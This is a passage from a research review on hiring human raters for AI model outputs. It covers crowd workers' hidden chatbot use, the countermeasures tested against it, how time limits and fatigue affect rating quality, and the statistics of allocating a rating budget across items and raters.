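*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) compared two platforms by giving the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 49 people on MTurk and 50 on Prolific in July and August 2025. The study flagged people who admitted using AI, who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. These criteria flagged 83.7% of the MTurk group and 8% of the Prolific group.

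These are suspected cases, and the samples are small. If 4 people out of 50 are suspected, the true rate could be from about 2% to 19%. Some of the MTurk figure may reflect other kinds of bad data, since 41% of MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordinated accounts. Still, the difference is much too large to be chance. The gap now matters mainly for interpreting older studies, because MTurk has closed.

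The best evidence on current platforms comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them with records of 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of these workers used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions. That share didn't rise detectably over the period.

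Unlike the earlier studies, this one covers ratings. About 53% of the assisted submissions included help with choices, ratings or exact answers. More than half involved attitudes, preferences, evaluations or other personal responses, which are what requesters want from human raters. The researchers didn't report how often people sought help rating model outputs.

The 1% may be too low, because three quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month, and the study didn't include their histories from those services. It could also be too high, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably use it for studies more often than the average worker. Sehgal and colleagues also found that assistance was more likely in longer and better-paid tasks, such as rating long model outputs.

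About 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. This makes small pools risky, because a requester who picked 12 of the 408 workers at random would have a 47% chance of including at least one of the 21 workers who used help most. However, the study's figures imply that those 21 had help on only about 5.5% of their submissions, so including one of them wouldn't necessarily ruin a dataset.

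Managed contractors use chatbots too, though there are no comparable figures for them. Cox, citing anonymous sources, reports that companies have dismissed several contractors for using AI while they worked on OpenAI's models. Related projects include rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers. One contractor said that "tons" of workers had been caught in a group of thousands.

### Which countermeasures worked

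Requesters have mostly relied on warnings and traditional checks. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 41 of the 44 researchers who had noticed language-model text in their data had expected it. Of those 41, 31 had taken precautions, most often warnings (21 researchers) or attention checks (19). The precautions didn't prevent the problem, though we can't tell from the survey how much worse it would have been without them.

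Two studies tested countermeasures directly. The table shows the estimated share of people who used a language model.

| Countermeasure | Where and when | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request not to use language models | Prolific, 2023 | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Source text shown as an image | Prolific, 2023 | 27.6% | 21.5% |
| Copy and paste disabled | Prolific, 2023 | 27.6% | 24.1% |
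| Direct request and image | Prolific, 2023 | 27.6% | 15.9% |
| Direct request and copy-paste disabled | Prolific, 2023 | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Request and promise not to use AI | Prolific, 2025 | 8% | 0% |
| Copy and paste disabled | MTurk, 2025 | 83.7% | At least 27.5% |

The 2023 figures come from the second experiment in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, which randomly assigned 720 people to nine conditions. Combining a direct request with an obstacle cut estimated language model use by more than 40%. Asking people to write "in your own words" made no significant difference. Showing text as an image is probably less effective now that chatbots can read images.

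These measures also had side effects. People who received the direct request wrote summaries with fewer of the abstract's key terms, even when the classifier judged the summaries to be human. Disabling copy and paste also removes one of the best signs that someone used a chatbot. Only 11 of the 31 people whom strict tests had identified as chatbot users admitted it when asked afterwards, so asking isn't a good substitute.

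In 2025, Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI users among 50 Prolific participants who had promised not to use AI, compared with four in a comparison group of 50, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On MTurk, disabling copy and paste seems to have replaced AI use with other problems. There, about 29% of participants gave low-quality answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy, and 14% had apparently altered or disabled the survey's tracking code.

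A request not to use AI may work better against AI agents that operate a web browser. Xu and Malkin tested three such agents in February 2026. Claude completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts but refused all 30 times when the survey included a request for human answers only. With that request, Perplexity's completions fell from 21 to 7. Gemini refused both versions every time. Newer agents may behave differently, and a determined user could choose one that doesn't refuse.

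Fast completion is a poor sign of chatbot use, although 28 of the 44 researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues had treated it as one. In the drone study, suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though this difference wasn't significant. Only 67% of them answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though the leading chatbots got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. If so, a written question can help identify careless raters even when they don't use a chatbot for the ratings.

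When the survey asked whom people would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 participants. In a rating task, the requester could ask for a one-sentence reason on a sample of items and look for similar wording across raters. This evidence is too weak to justify withholding an individual's pay. Under the guidance Cox obtained, reviewers should not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern of someone's work rather than a single clue.

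Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended answers, so ratings need separate safeguards. Requesters can log when raters leave the page, but a rater who opens another tab may be checking a fact, which is what the requester wants. Payment does little to discourage chatbot use either. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions had clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker's quality across many studies, because the few heavy chatbot users are easier to identify from a long record than from one task.

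Requesters sometimes introduce the same contamination themselves by showing raters a model's suggested labels to save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowd workers. Those who saw a language model's suggestions largely adopted them, and they worked no faster but felt more confident. Language models evaluated against the resulting labels scored much higher than they did against labels from workers who saw no suggestions.

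## Task length, time limits and fatigue

Comparing two chatbot answers may take six minutes, but judging a transcript of everything an AI agent did on a task often takes half an hour. Raters spend that time reading and answering the requester's questions, and may tire if they judge many such items in a row. The requester can control the cost by limiting the time per item, but this doesn't reduce the amount of reading.

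### Longer texts and extra questions

A rater who reads 240 words a minute needs about four more minutes for every additional 1,000 words. At $15 an hour, and with the fees and losses assumed earlier, that adds about $1.80 to the cost of a usable rating.

An extra question about a text the rater has already read is often cheaper than a question about a new text. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators*, paid $35.50 an hour, and raters took about six minutes to judge an item on five or six criteria. Each criterion therefore cost at most 60 to 70 cents, even with reading time included. Some questions take longer than others. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters spent more time on the soundness of an answer's content than on its presentation. They also had to point out specific problems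 whenever they gave a low score. This rule makes high scores quicker to give, so raters who earn a fixed amount per item may score too generously.

Fixed payments reward skimming, and the problem grows when items differ in length. Suppose every comparison pays $1.50 and takes two minutes plus reading time. Comparing two 200-word answers takes 3.7 minutes, so the rater earns about $24.50 an hour. Comparing two 1,200-word answers takes 12 minutes, and hourly pay falls to $7.50. Careful raters therefore have a reason to avoid long items, which leaves more of those items to raters who skim. Paying 50 cents plus about ten cents per 100 words would keep careful raters near $15 an hour at any length, although skimming would still pay better.

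### One overall score or many small judgments

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on systems that write summaries of at least 150 words. People judged the long summaries in only 44 of these papers. In 37 of the 44, raters gave one judgment of the whole summary, and in six they judged smaller parts. Although 33 of the 44 used several raters per summary, only 12 reported how much the raters agreed.

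The researchers then compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one, three raters gave each summary an overall score for how well the source supported its claims. In the other, the researchers split each summary into short units, mostly clauses, and three raters marked each unit as supported by the source or not. The summary's score was the share of units marked as supported. The table shows the standard deviation between raters on a 100-point scale.

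| Summaries | One overall score | Clause by clause | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 | 63% |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 | 38% |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 | 21% |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 | 44% |

Some of the reduction in spread occurs because errors on individual clauses partly cancel out when averaged. It doesn't seem to come from giving every summary nearly the same score, which would make the smaller spread worthless. When Krishna and colleagues correlated human scores with automatic ones, the clause-level scores gave much more precise estimates of the correlation. Both methods of human scoring also ranked the systems in the same order.

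The two versions aren't entirely comparable, because different people did each one and the clause-level raters also saw highlighted passages from the source. Clause-level scores treat all clauses as equally important, so a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong date.

The highlights probably made little difference. In a separate test with planted errors, raters were right 93% of the time without them and 92% with them. They took a median of 41 seconds per clause without highlights and 48 with them. Highlights saved time on the first five clauses of a summary (85 seconds each instead of 116), but raters soon knew the source well enough not to need them. That familiarity is a good reason to give all the questions about one document to the same rater.

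### Judging only part of a summary

Krishna and colleagues tested whether raters could judge fewer clauses by keeping a random half of each rater's finished judgments. Scores from these halves ranked the summaries similarly to the full scores, with a Kendall's τ of 0.78 to 0.89. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs stay in the same order. But the spread between raters rose by 30–40%. For biomedical articles, judging 30% of the clauses or fewer produced a wider spread than asking for one overall score.

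Judging half the clauses also saves less than half the time, because raters still need time to learn the source. Suppose a summary has 23 clauses, and the first five take 116 seconds each and the rest 41. Dropping 12 clauses cuts the work from 22 minutes to 14, or by 37%. Because the scores also vary more, a requester would need 1.7 to 2 times as many ratings to compensate, but the time saved allows only 1.6 times as many. Partial judging can still be worthwhile if the requester uses that time to cover more outputs.

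Rating only a random half of a summary is riskier when errors are rare. If one clause is wrong, a rater has a 50% chance of not seeing it. If three raters each see an independently chosen half, there is still a 12.5% chance that none of them sees it. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but it mattered little in their study because the systems they tested made so many errors.

### Who could find the errors

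Krishna and colleagues first tried to recruit raters on MTurk, limiting the job to workers with "Masters" status and an approval rate of at least 90%. In a qualification test, candidates had to decide whether a source supported each clause, and half the clauses contained planted errors. The MTurk workers were right 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15. On Upwork, a marketplace for longer jobs, freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

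The gap is larger than it looks, because guessing would score 50%. By the calculation used earlier for screened raters, one freelancer's judgment is worth about 11 MTurk judgments. However, the researchers had interviewed the nine freelancers beforehand, so the test can't separate the platform's effect from the effects of experience and selection. They hired the six who scored at least 85%.

### Sentences or whole paragraphs

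Splitting a task can also make the results worse. Łajewska and Balog (2023), in *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search*, asked people to highlight the parts of a passage that answered a question, which is a labelling task and doesn't involve judging model outputs. Some raters worked on whole paragraphs, while others first chose the relevant sentences and then highlighted text within single sentences.

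In the table, agreement is the amount of text that all raters highlighted, divided by the amount that at least one rater highlighted. The last column measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the raters matched PhD students trained for the task.

| Version and raters | Median time per paragraph | Cost per rating | Agreement | Match with trained students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph, regular MTurk workers | 182 seconds | $0.36 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
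| Paragraph, MTurk masters | 63 seconds | $0.38 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Paragraph, Prolific workers | 154 seconds | $0.51 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Paragraph, trained students | 96 seconds | Unpaid | 0.25 | – |
| Sentence, regular MTurk workers | 977 seconds | $0.43 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Sentence, MTurk masters | 305 seconds | $0.56 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Agreement was much higher in the sentence version, but Łajewska and Balog warn against comparing the two directly. Raters have fewer ways to differ within a sentence than within a paragraph. The sentence version also had three raters per text instead of five, and each additional rater can only reduce the text that everyone highlighted. Raters matched the trained students less closely in the sentence version, and Łajewska and Balog concluded that the paragraph version produced better data.

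The sentence version took about five times as long but cost only 19% more with regular workers and 47% more with masters. Based on the recorded times, regular workers would have earned less than $2 an hour, though the researchers had aimed to pay above the US minimum wage. Some of the recorded time may have been breaks between small tasks.

Splitting may have worked better in *LONGEVAL* because its raters had more context. They judged one clause at a time but could still see the whole summary and its source, whereas Łajewska and Balog's raters could not see the surrounding paragraph when they highlighted text in a sentence.

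### When splitting a 30-minute judgment pays

Suppose a rater spends 20 minutes reading a long answer and ten minutes deciding on an overall score. If the requester replaces the overall score with ten yes/no questions that take 2.5 minutes each, the total time rises from 30 to 45 minutes. At $30 an hour, with the same fees and losses as before, the cost of a usable rating rises from $25.93 to $38.89. A budget of $3,889 then buys 100 sets of ten answers instead of 150 overall scores.

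The standard error of an average is the spread of the ratings divided by the square root of their number. If a split rating costs r times as much, splitting reduces the error only if

spread after / spread before < 1 / √r

With r = 1.5, the right-hand side is 0.82, so the spread must fall by at least 18%. Splitting the ten questions among ten raters would cost far more, because each rater would have to read the answer. This would take 225 minutes in total, so the spread would have to fall by 63%.

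The 18% applies when the requester cares only about a fixed set of outputs. A requester estimating a model's average score on all the prompts it might receive also has to allow for differences between outputs, which splitting doesn't reduce. Suppose each output gets one rating, true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and overall scores from different raters have a standard deviation of 14. The combined variance is 15² + 14² = 421, and splitting must bring it below 421 / r.

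| Extra cost of splitting | Required fall in rater spread, fixed set of outputs | Required fall, model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11% | 24% |
| 50% | 18% | 47% |
| 75% | 24% | 72% |
| 100% | 29% | Impossible |

The average reduction of 44% in *LONGEVAL* would easily justify the 50% increase in cost for scoring a fixed set of outputs, but not quite for estimating a model's average score. If every output had three ratings in both versions, even perfect agreement between raters wouldn't justify the extra cost of estimating that average. Most of the remaining error would come from the choice of outputs, so the money would be better spent on rating more outputs.

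### Agent transcripts

Transcripts take a long time to judge even when software does part of the work. In *Counsel* (2026), raters reviewed errors that an LLM judge had flagged, which took about 20 minutes per transcript on one benchmark and about 30 on another that involved code. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), experienced engineers took 68 minutes per case to compare pairs of plans and programs for testing agents. Each judged 40 cases, or about 45 hours of work, after two hours of training.

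Raters can still agree well about long transcripts if the question is simple. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students decided whether agents had completed tasks on a phone. Pairs of raters agreed 88.4% of the time, which implies a kappa of about 0.77 because roughly half the attempts succeeded. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 on a similar question about agents that operate computers.

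Finding where an agent went wrong is much harder. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the step that caused a failure. Two raters chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. They agreed more often, 66.1% of the time, on which role was responsible for the failure. The studies used different agents, so they don't isolate the effect of the question. But a requester who only needs to know which agent succeeds more often doesn't need to pay raters to look for causes.

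### Minimum reading times

Requesters can remove workers who finish too fast, as *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) did with a threshold of 180 seconds per page. They can also disable the submit button for a while.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, used a 20-second delay on MTurk. They had GPT-4 write correct and deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions, and 377 crowd raters compared the answers in pairs. Wu and Aji then converted the results to Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often each player will win from the gap between their ratings.

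Crowd raters gave the correct 100-word answers an Elo rating of 1091 and rated those with several major factual errors 1025. This gap implies that a correct answer would win only about 59% of the time. Among raters with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, the gap was 270 points, which implies a win rate of about 83%. These raters took around two minutes per comparison.

The study had no group without the delay, so it can't show whether the delay helped. But 20 seconds is too short to read two 100-word answers, which takes about 50 seconds at normal speed, and a rater can wait out the delay without reading. More specific questions didn't help the crowd. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with major errors scored 955.

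### Maximum times

A time limit reduces the requester's bill, but raters may check less as a result. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post that reproduces an article from The Guardian, describes a contractor who rated answers from Google's models. Her limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. Reading 500 words takes around two minutes, so the cut would have more than halved the time left for checking a single response. At the $16 to $21 an hour that Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* gives for such raters, the shorter limit would save $4 to $5.25 per task. Google told The Guardian that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models.

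Some limits have been much shorter. People who assessed Google's earlier chatbot Bard sometimes had only three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which cites Bloomberg. In the CWA survey of US data workers, more than half of those with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work.

Experiments on reading comprehension suggest that tight time limits reduce accuracy and change how people work. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), accuracy rose when the time limit increased from 60 to 90 seconds. *QuALITY* (2021) gave people 45 seconds to find an answer in a long article. They were right 48.2% of the time and improved with practice, probably by getting better at searching. Searching works for finding a specific fact, but a rater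 who searches a long model output can miss errors they weren't looking for.

Automatic monitoring can also drive raters away from long items. *digital boss* (Salomons, 2026) describes AI training work, including reviews of model outputs, in which software reassigned a task if the rater ran out of time. The employer also measured productivity by mouse movement and could restrict a rater's access to work if the score fell below 65%. Salomons therefore stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or video. This is one person's account, but requesters who use such a score should check which raters still accept long items.

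A better way to set a limit is to time a pilot. A pilot for *Testing the Testers* (2025) suggested allowing raters about twice the length of the audio they judged, and the median times in the full study confirmed this. Krishna and colleagues gave freelancers a time estimate but paid them for the time they took, even when they went over by an hour. Some items are too long for any reasonable limit. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked raters to spend no more than 20 minutes on each judgment, although some documents ran to over 100 pages and a person can read only about 4,800 words in that time.

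### Fatigue and long campaigns

Most direct evidence on fatigue comes from tasks other than rating model outputs. In *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025), untrained people described images 38% more slowly in the fourth ten-minute round. Li and colleagues noticed that raters of model outputs tended to slow down midway, and checked the raters' work every few batches.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, over about ten weeks. The students' agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven main batches to 0.60 in the last. With five possible labels, this corresponds to raw agreement falling from about 94% to 68%. Two of them also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may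 mean they were paying less attention.

Labelling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds during training to under nine by the sixth batch, but most of that decrease came before agreement dropped. Agreement was more closely related to how far apart in time the students labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches had longer gaps and coincided with university deadlines, so the study can't separate fatigue from other changes over time. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that the students sometimes worked together, although they were supposed to label independently.

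Requesters can limit the effects of fatigue by dividing the work into shorter sessions. After comparing sentences and paragraphs, Łajewska and Balog released the main job in daily batches of about 46 passages to avoid fatigue, and gave feedback after each batch. Agreement reached 0.38, higher than among the trained students, but the 15 workers had also passed a qualification task, so shorter sessions may not explain the higher agreement.

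Timing logs can also show whether a rater starts to rush partway through. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used them to check seven raters who each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories, nearly four hours of reading at normal speed. One rater was unusually fast, but the researchers kept the ratings because this person read professionally and worked at a steady pace. Leaving these ratings out didn't substantially change the results.

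Repeating a few early items near the end gives more direct evidence of whether late ratings are worse. Speed alone can't show this, and neither can an endurance task that people pass just by finishing. The requester should also shuffle the items, because if raters judge all of model A's outputs before model B's, any effect of fatigue will look like a difference between the models.

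## Dividing a fixed budget between items and raters

A budget of 500 ratings can cover 100 items five times or 500 items once. The better choice depends on how much the items differ, how much raters disagree and what the requester wants to learn. The requester also needs to know whether 500 ratings are enough to support a decision.

### How many ratings a small difference needs

If each of n ratings comes from a different rater and a different item, the observed share that favours model B has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equally good models. It does this by counting a difference as real only if the observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. For the test to succeed 90% of the time (a power of 90%), the true preference margin δ (how far B's share is from one half) has to lie another 1.28 standard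 errors beyond that threshold. So

δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n, which gives n = 3.24² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) gives the example of a model that wins 56% of its comparisons, a margin of 0.06. Detecting that margin takes 731 ratings, which cost $2,186 at the $2.99 per usable rating calculated earlier for a six-minute comparison. Accepting a power of 80% would reduce this to 545 ratings and about $1,630.

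| Share preferring B | Margin δ | Ratings needed | Cost at $2.99 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | $197 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | $786 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 | $2,186 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 | $3,145 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,575 | $19,659 |

These are minimums, partly because the formula leaves out ties. Among the closest pairs of models Lee studied, the median tie rate was 21%. At that rate, a requester would need about 930 ratings to get 731 with a clear preference.

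Lee recommends estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 ratings. A pilot that size can reveal a large difference but is too small to plan for a small one. If B wins 28 of 50 pilot comparisons, the estimated margin is 0.06, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.20. B could be worse than A, or so much better that 66 ratings would have been enough to detect the difference. It is safer to decide which margin would justify switching models and buy enough ratings to detect a margin of that size.

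Many published evaluations have been too small to detect modest differences. According to *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), human evaluations of summarisation systems typically covered 50 to 100 texts. The power to detect a small difference between systems was about 0.20 with 100 texts and about 0.50 with 500. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimated that detecting a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 with 100 items takes at least ten ratings per item. If a study this small finds no significant difference, that is only weak evidence that the models are equally good.

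### How often models are this close

Lee examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter their own prompts and choose between two models' answers. The median margin was 0.32, which would take 26 votes to detect. But six pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less, and their median margin of 0.072 would take about 506 votes to detect.

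Close pairs are probably more common inside a company, because developers often compare successive versions of one model, while a public leaderboard also compares strong models with weak ones. They were also more common on BigCodeArena, where voters can run the code that models write. There, 27 of 66 pairs (41%) had margins of 0.10 or less. Some of these margins are very uncertain, because Lee included pairs with as few as ten votes.

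The evidence is mixed for Lee's further claim that differences between models are easier to detect on MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of curated prompts. Three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs (20%) were close, with a median margin of 0.037, which takes 1,878 votes to detect. The median margin across all MT-Bench pairs was 0.285, slightly smaller than on Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench did separate models more clearly with 50 votes per pair, but that comparison seems to include many more Arena pairs than the original 34.

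Lee's explanation is that preferences vary about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. But Arena prompts almost never repeat for the same pair of models, so each prompt's "win rate" is a single vote, either 0 or 1. The variance of such votes is p(1 − p), where p is the overall win rate, so it can't be used to separate variation between prompts from variation between voters.

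Choosing prompts carefully can still reduce the number of ratings needed. If raters are evenly split on half the prompts and prefer B 62% of the time on the rest, B wins 56% overall and the requester needs 731 ratings. Using only the prompts where raters prefer B would double the margin to 0.12 and reduce the number to 183, but the result would then apply only to that kind of prompt.

### Why clever allocation rarely helps

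Lee proves that moving ratings to the prompts where the models differ most, in order to save money, can't substantially improve the worst case compared with sampling each type of prompt in proportion to its share of the total. If the models differ by similar amounts everywhere, a rating on a coding prompt is no more informative than one on a cooking prompt. If the requester neglects one type of prompt, that may be where the models differ.

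Lee does find a possible gain from a two-stage method when the difference is concentrated in a few prompt types. The requester first collects a few ratings on every type, then spends the remaining budget on the types with the largest observed margins. Lee tested this by replaying existing votes. On Chatbot Arena, with prompts grouped into broad types such as language, the method did not improve power on average and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1% across 15 pairs, still barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

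The first stage is difficult because it has to detect differences with even fewer ratings. For ten types of prompt, Lee's rule implies at least 23 ratings each, or 230 in total. The standard error for each type is then about 0.10. If B truly wins 60% of comparisons on one type, it will appear no better than A on that type about one time in six.

The method is also designed to find large margins in either direction, while most requesters want to know which model is better overall. If model B is better at code and worse at poetry by the same amount, the two models count as clearly different. Concentrating the ratings on code could then make B look better overall when it isn't.

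### More items or more ratings per item

So far, every rating has covered a different item. If N items receive K ratings each, the variance of the overall average is

σ²(item)/N + σ²(rating)/(NK)

Here σ²(item) measures how much the true level of preference varies from item to item, and σ²(rating) measures how much ratings of the same item vary. Extra ratings per item reduce only the second part, while extra items reduce both. If the total number of ratings, NK, is fixed, the second part is fixed too, and the first is smallest when K is 1.

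A pilot with two ratings per item is enough to estimate both variances. When raters choose between two answers, σ²(rating) is half the rate at which two raters disagree about the same item. If they agree 68% of the time, σ²(rating) is 0.32 / 2 = 0.16. The total variance is about 0.25 when votes split nearly evenly, so σ²(item) is about 0.09. The item share of the total is then 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. Kappa is also 0.36 here, close to the average of 0.33 in the conversational evaluation described earlier.

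The table shows what these values imply for 500 ratings. The third column gives the number of ratings on separate items that would be equally informative.

| Items | Ratings per item | Equivalent separate ratings | Margin detected with 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.07 |
| 250 | 2 | 368 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 5 | 205 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 10 | 118 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 50 | 27 | 0.31 |

With five ratings per item, the requester needs 1 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.44 times as many ratings as with one rating per item. Detecting a margin of 0.06 would take 1,784 ratings and cost about $5,330. The multiple rises as raters agree more, because a second rating adds little if it nearly always matches the first.

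Analysts can also mistakenly treat five ratings of one item as five independent observations. In the 100-item design, this would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 21%. Averaging each item's ratings and then testing the 100 averages avoids this error.

Repeated outputs from the same prompt raise a similar problem. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, plans for people to judge 600 responses from each of 12 systems, six for each of 100 test items. Two raters judge each response, which makes 14,400 ratings, or 576 hours of work. The protocol's first planned saving is to collect fewer responses per item, which lowers precision less than cutting the same number of responses by removing whole items. Using a second rater for only a sample of responses could save up to another half of the hours.

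This preference for more items applies only when the requester wants to generalise to other prompts. For a fixed list, such as a set of safety tests, the total number of ratings matters instead, provided they are spread evenly over the list.

### When each item has its own cost

New items may be expensive. An expert might have to write each prompt, or an AI agent might need hours of computing time to produce each transcript. If an item costs a and each rating costs c, N items with K ratings cost N(a + cK). For a fixed budget B, N is B / (a + cK), and the variance becomes

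[σ²(item) + σ²(rating)/K] × (a + cK) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on K. One, σ²(item) × cK, grows with K because money spent on extra ratings is no longer available for items. The other, σ²(rating) × a/K, shrinks with K because each expensive item yields more information. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of ratings per item is

K = √[(a / c) × (σ²(rating) / σ²(item))]

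The table applies this rule with the variances from before, rounding to a whole number and never going below one.

| Cost per item | Cost per rating | K from the formula | Ratings to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3 | 0 | 1 |
| $3 | $3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| $30 | $3 | 4.2 | 4 |
| $100 | $3 | 7.7 | 8 |
| $30 | $127 | 0.6 | 1 |

The exact number of ratings per item matters little. With $30 items and $3 ratings, a budget of $4,200 buys 100 items with four ratings each. Using two or eight ratings per item would raise the standard error by only about 5%, while using one would raise it by 23%. The last row shows that repeated ratings aren't worthwhile, even for a costly item, if the ratings cost more than the item, as they would with the 45-minute expert task priced earlier.

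*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot to find out where the variation comes from before choosing a design. Researchers in educational testing have long planned studies this way, using generalizability theory. The pilot has to vary everything that will vary in the full study, including the raters.

### How many different raters

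Differences between raters add a third term to the variance, σ²(rater)/R, where R is the number of different people. The term doesn't depend on N, the number of items, so paying the same people to rate more items doesn't reduce it.

For scores, this part includes leniency. Suppose raters' leniency has a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale. If three raters score only model A's answers and three others score only model B's, the difference between the models will have a standard error of about 0.4 points, even after thousands of items. Having every rater score both models removes this error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains in a tutorial on generalizability theory that differences in leniency affect absolute scores but not the ranking of the responses, provided the same raters judge them all.

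Raters can also differ in which model they prefer, and having each rater judge both models doesn't remove that variation. In the earlier example, the share of comparisons in which people prefer B varied between raters with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so σ²(rater) is 0.01. Detecting a margin of 0.06 requires a total variance of at most 0.00034, so the requester would need at least 30 raters even with unlimited items.

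Screening costs make it expensive to add raters, but the square-root rule can balance the two. It gives the best number of ratings per person if the cost of screening someone replaces the cost of an item. Screening costs $40 per rater in the worked example, and each rating costs another $2.59. With 0.24 of the variance coming from items and individual ratings, the best number is

√[(40 / 2.59) × (0.24 / 0.01)] ≈ 19

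With about 66 people giving 19 ratings each, a requester could then detect a margin of 0.06 for about $5,900. With 100 ratings each, the requester would need only 36 people but would spend about $10,800.

*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) shows what can happen when analysts ignore differences between raters. Steen and Markert recruited 60 raters on Prolific to score five summaries of each of 100 news articles, four written by different systems and one reference summary. They used the scores to simulate studies in which all systems were equally good but raters differed in strictness and in which system they preferred. When three people rated everything, ordinary significance tests found a difference between systems in about 40% of the simulated studies, instead of the intended 5%. With 60 raters, the rate was about 8%.

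They suggest using a statistical model that accounts for differences between raters, or averaging over groups of ratings that share no raters or documents. Either method needs a record of who rated what. Of the 95 summary evaluations they surveyed, only 26 fully described how the work was divided among raters.

### The reliability of an average

Raters can disagree about individual items and still rank models consistently. Steen and Markert's raters agreed little about the coherence of individual summaries (alpha = 0.22). But when Steen and Markert repeatedly split the data into halves with no raters or documents in common, the summarization systems' average scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.96.

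The Spearman-Brown formula shows how averaging increases reliability. If ρ is the reliability of one rating, meaning the share of its variance that comes from real differences between items, then the reliability of an average of K ratings is

Kρ / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

The formula follows from the variance split because averaging K ratings divides σ²(rating) by K and leaves σ²(item) unchanged. It assumes raters make independent errors, so a shared preference for long answers would count as reliability.

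| Reliability of one rating | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 15 | Ratings needed to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 32 |
| 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 16 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 6 |

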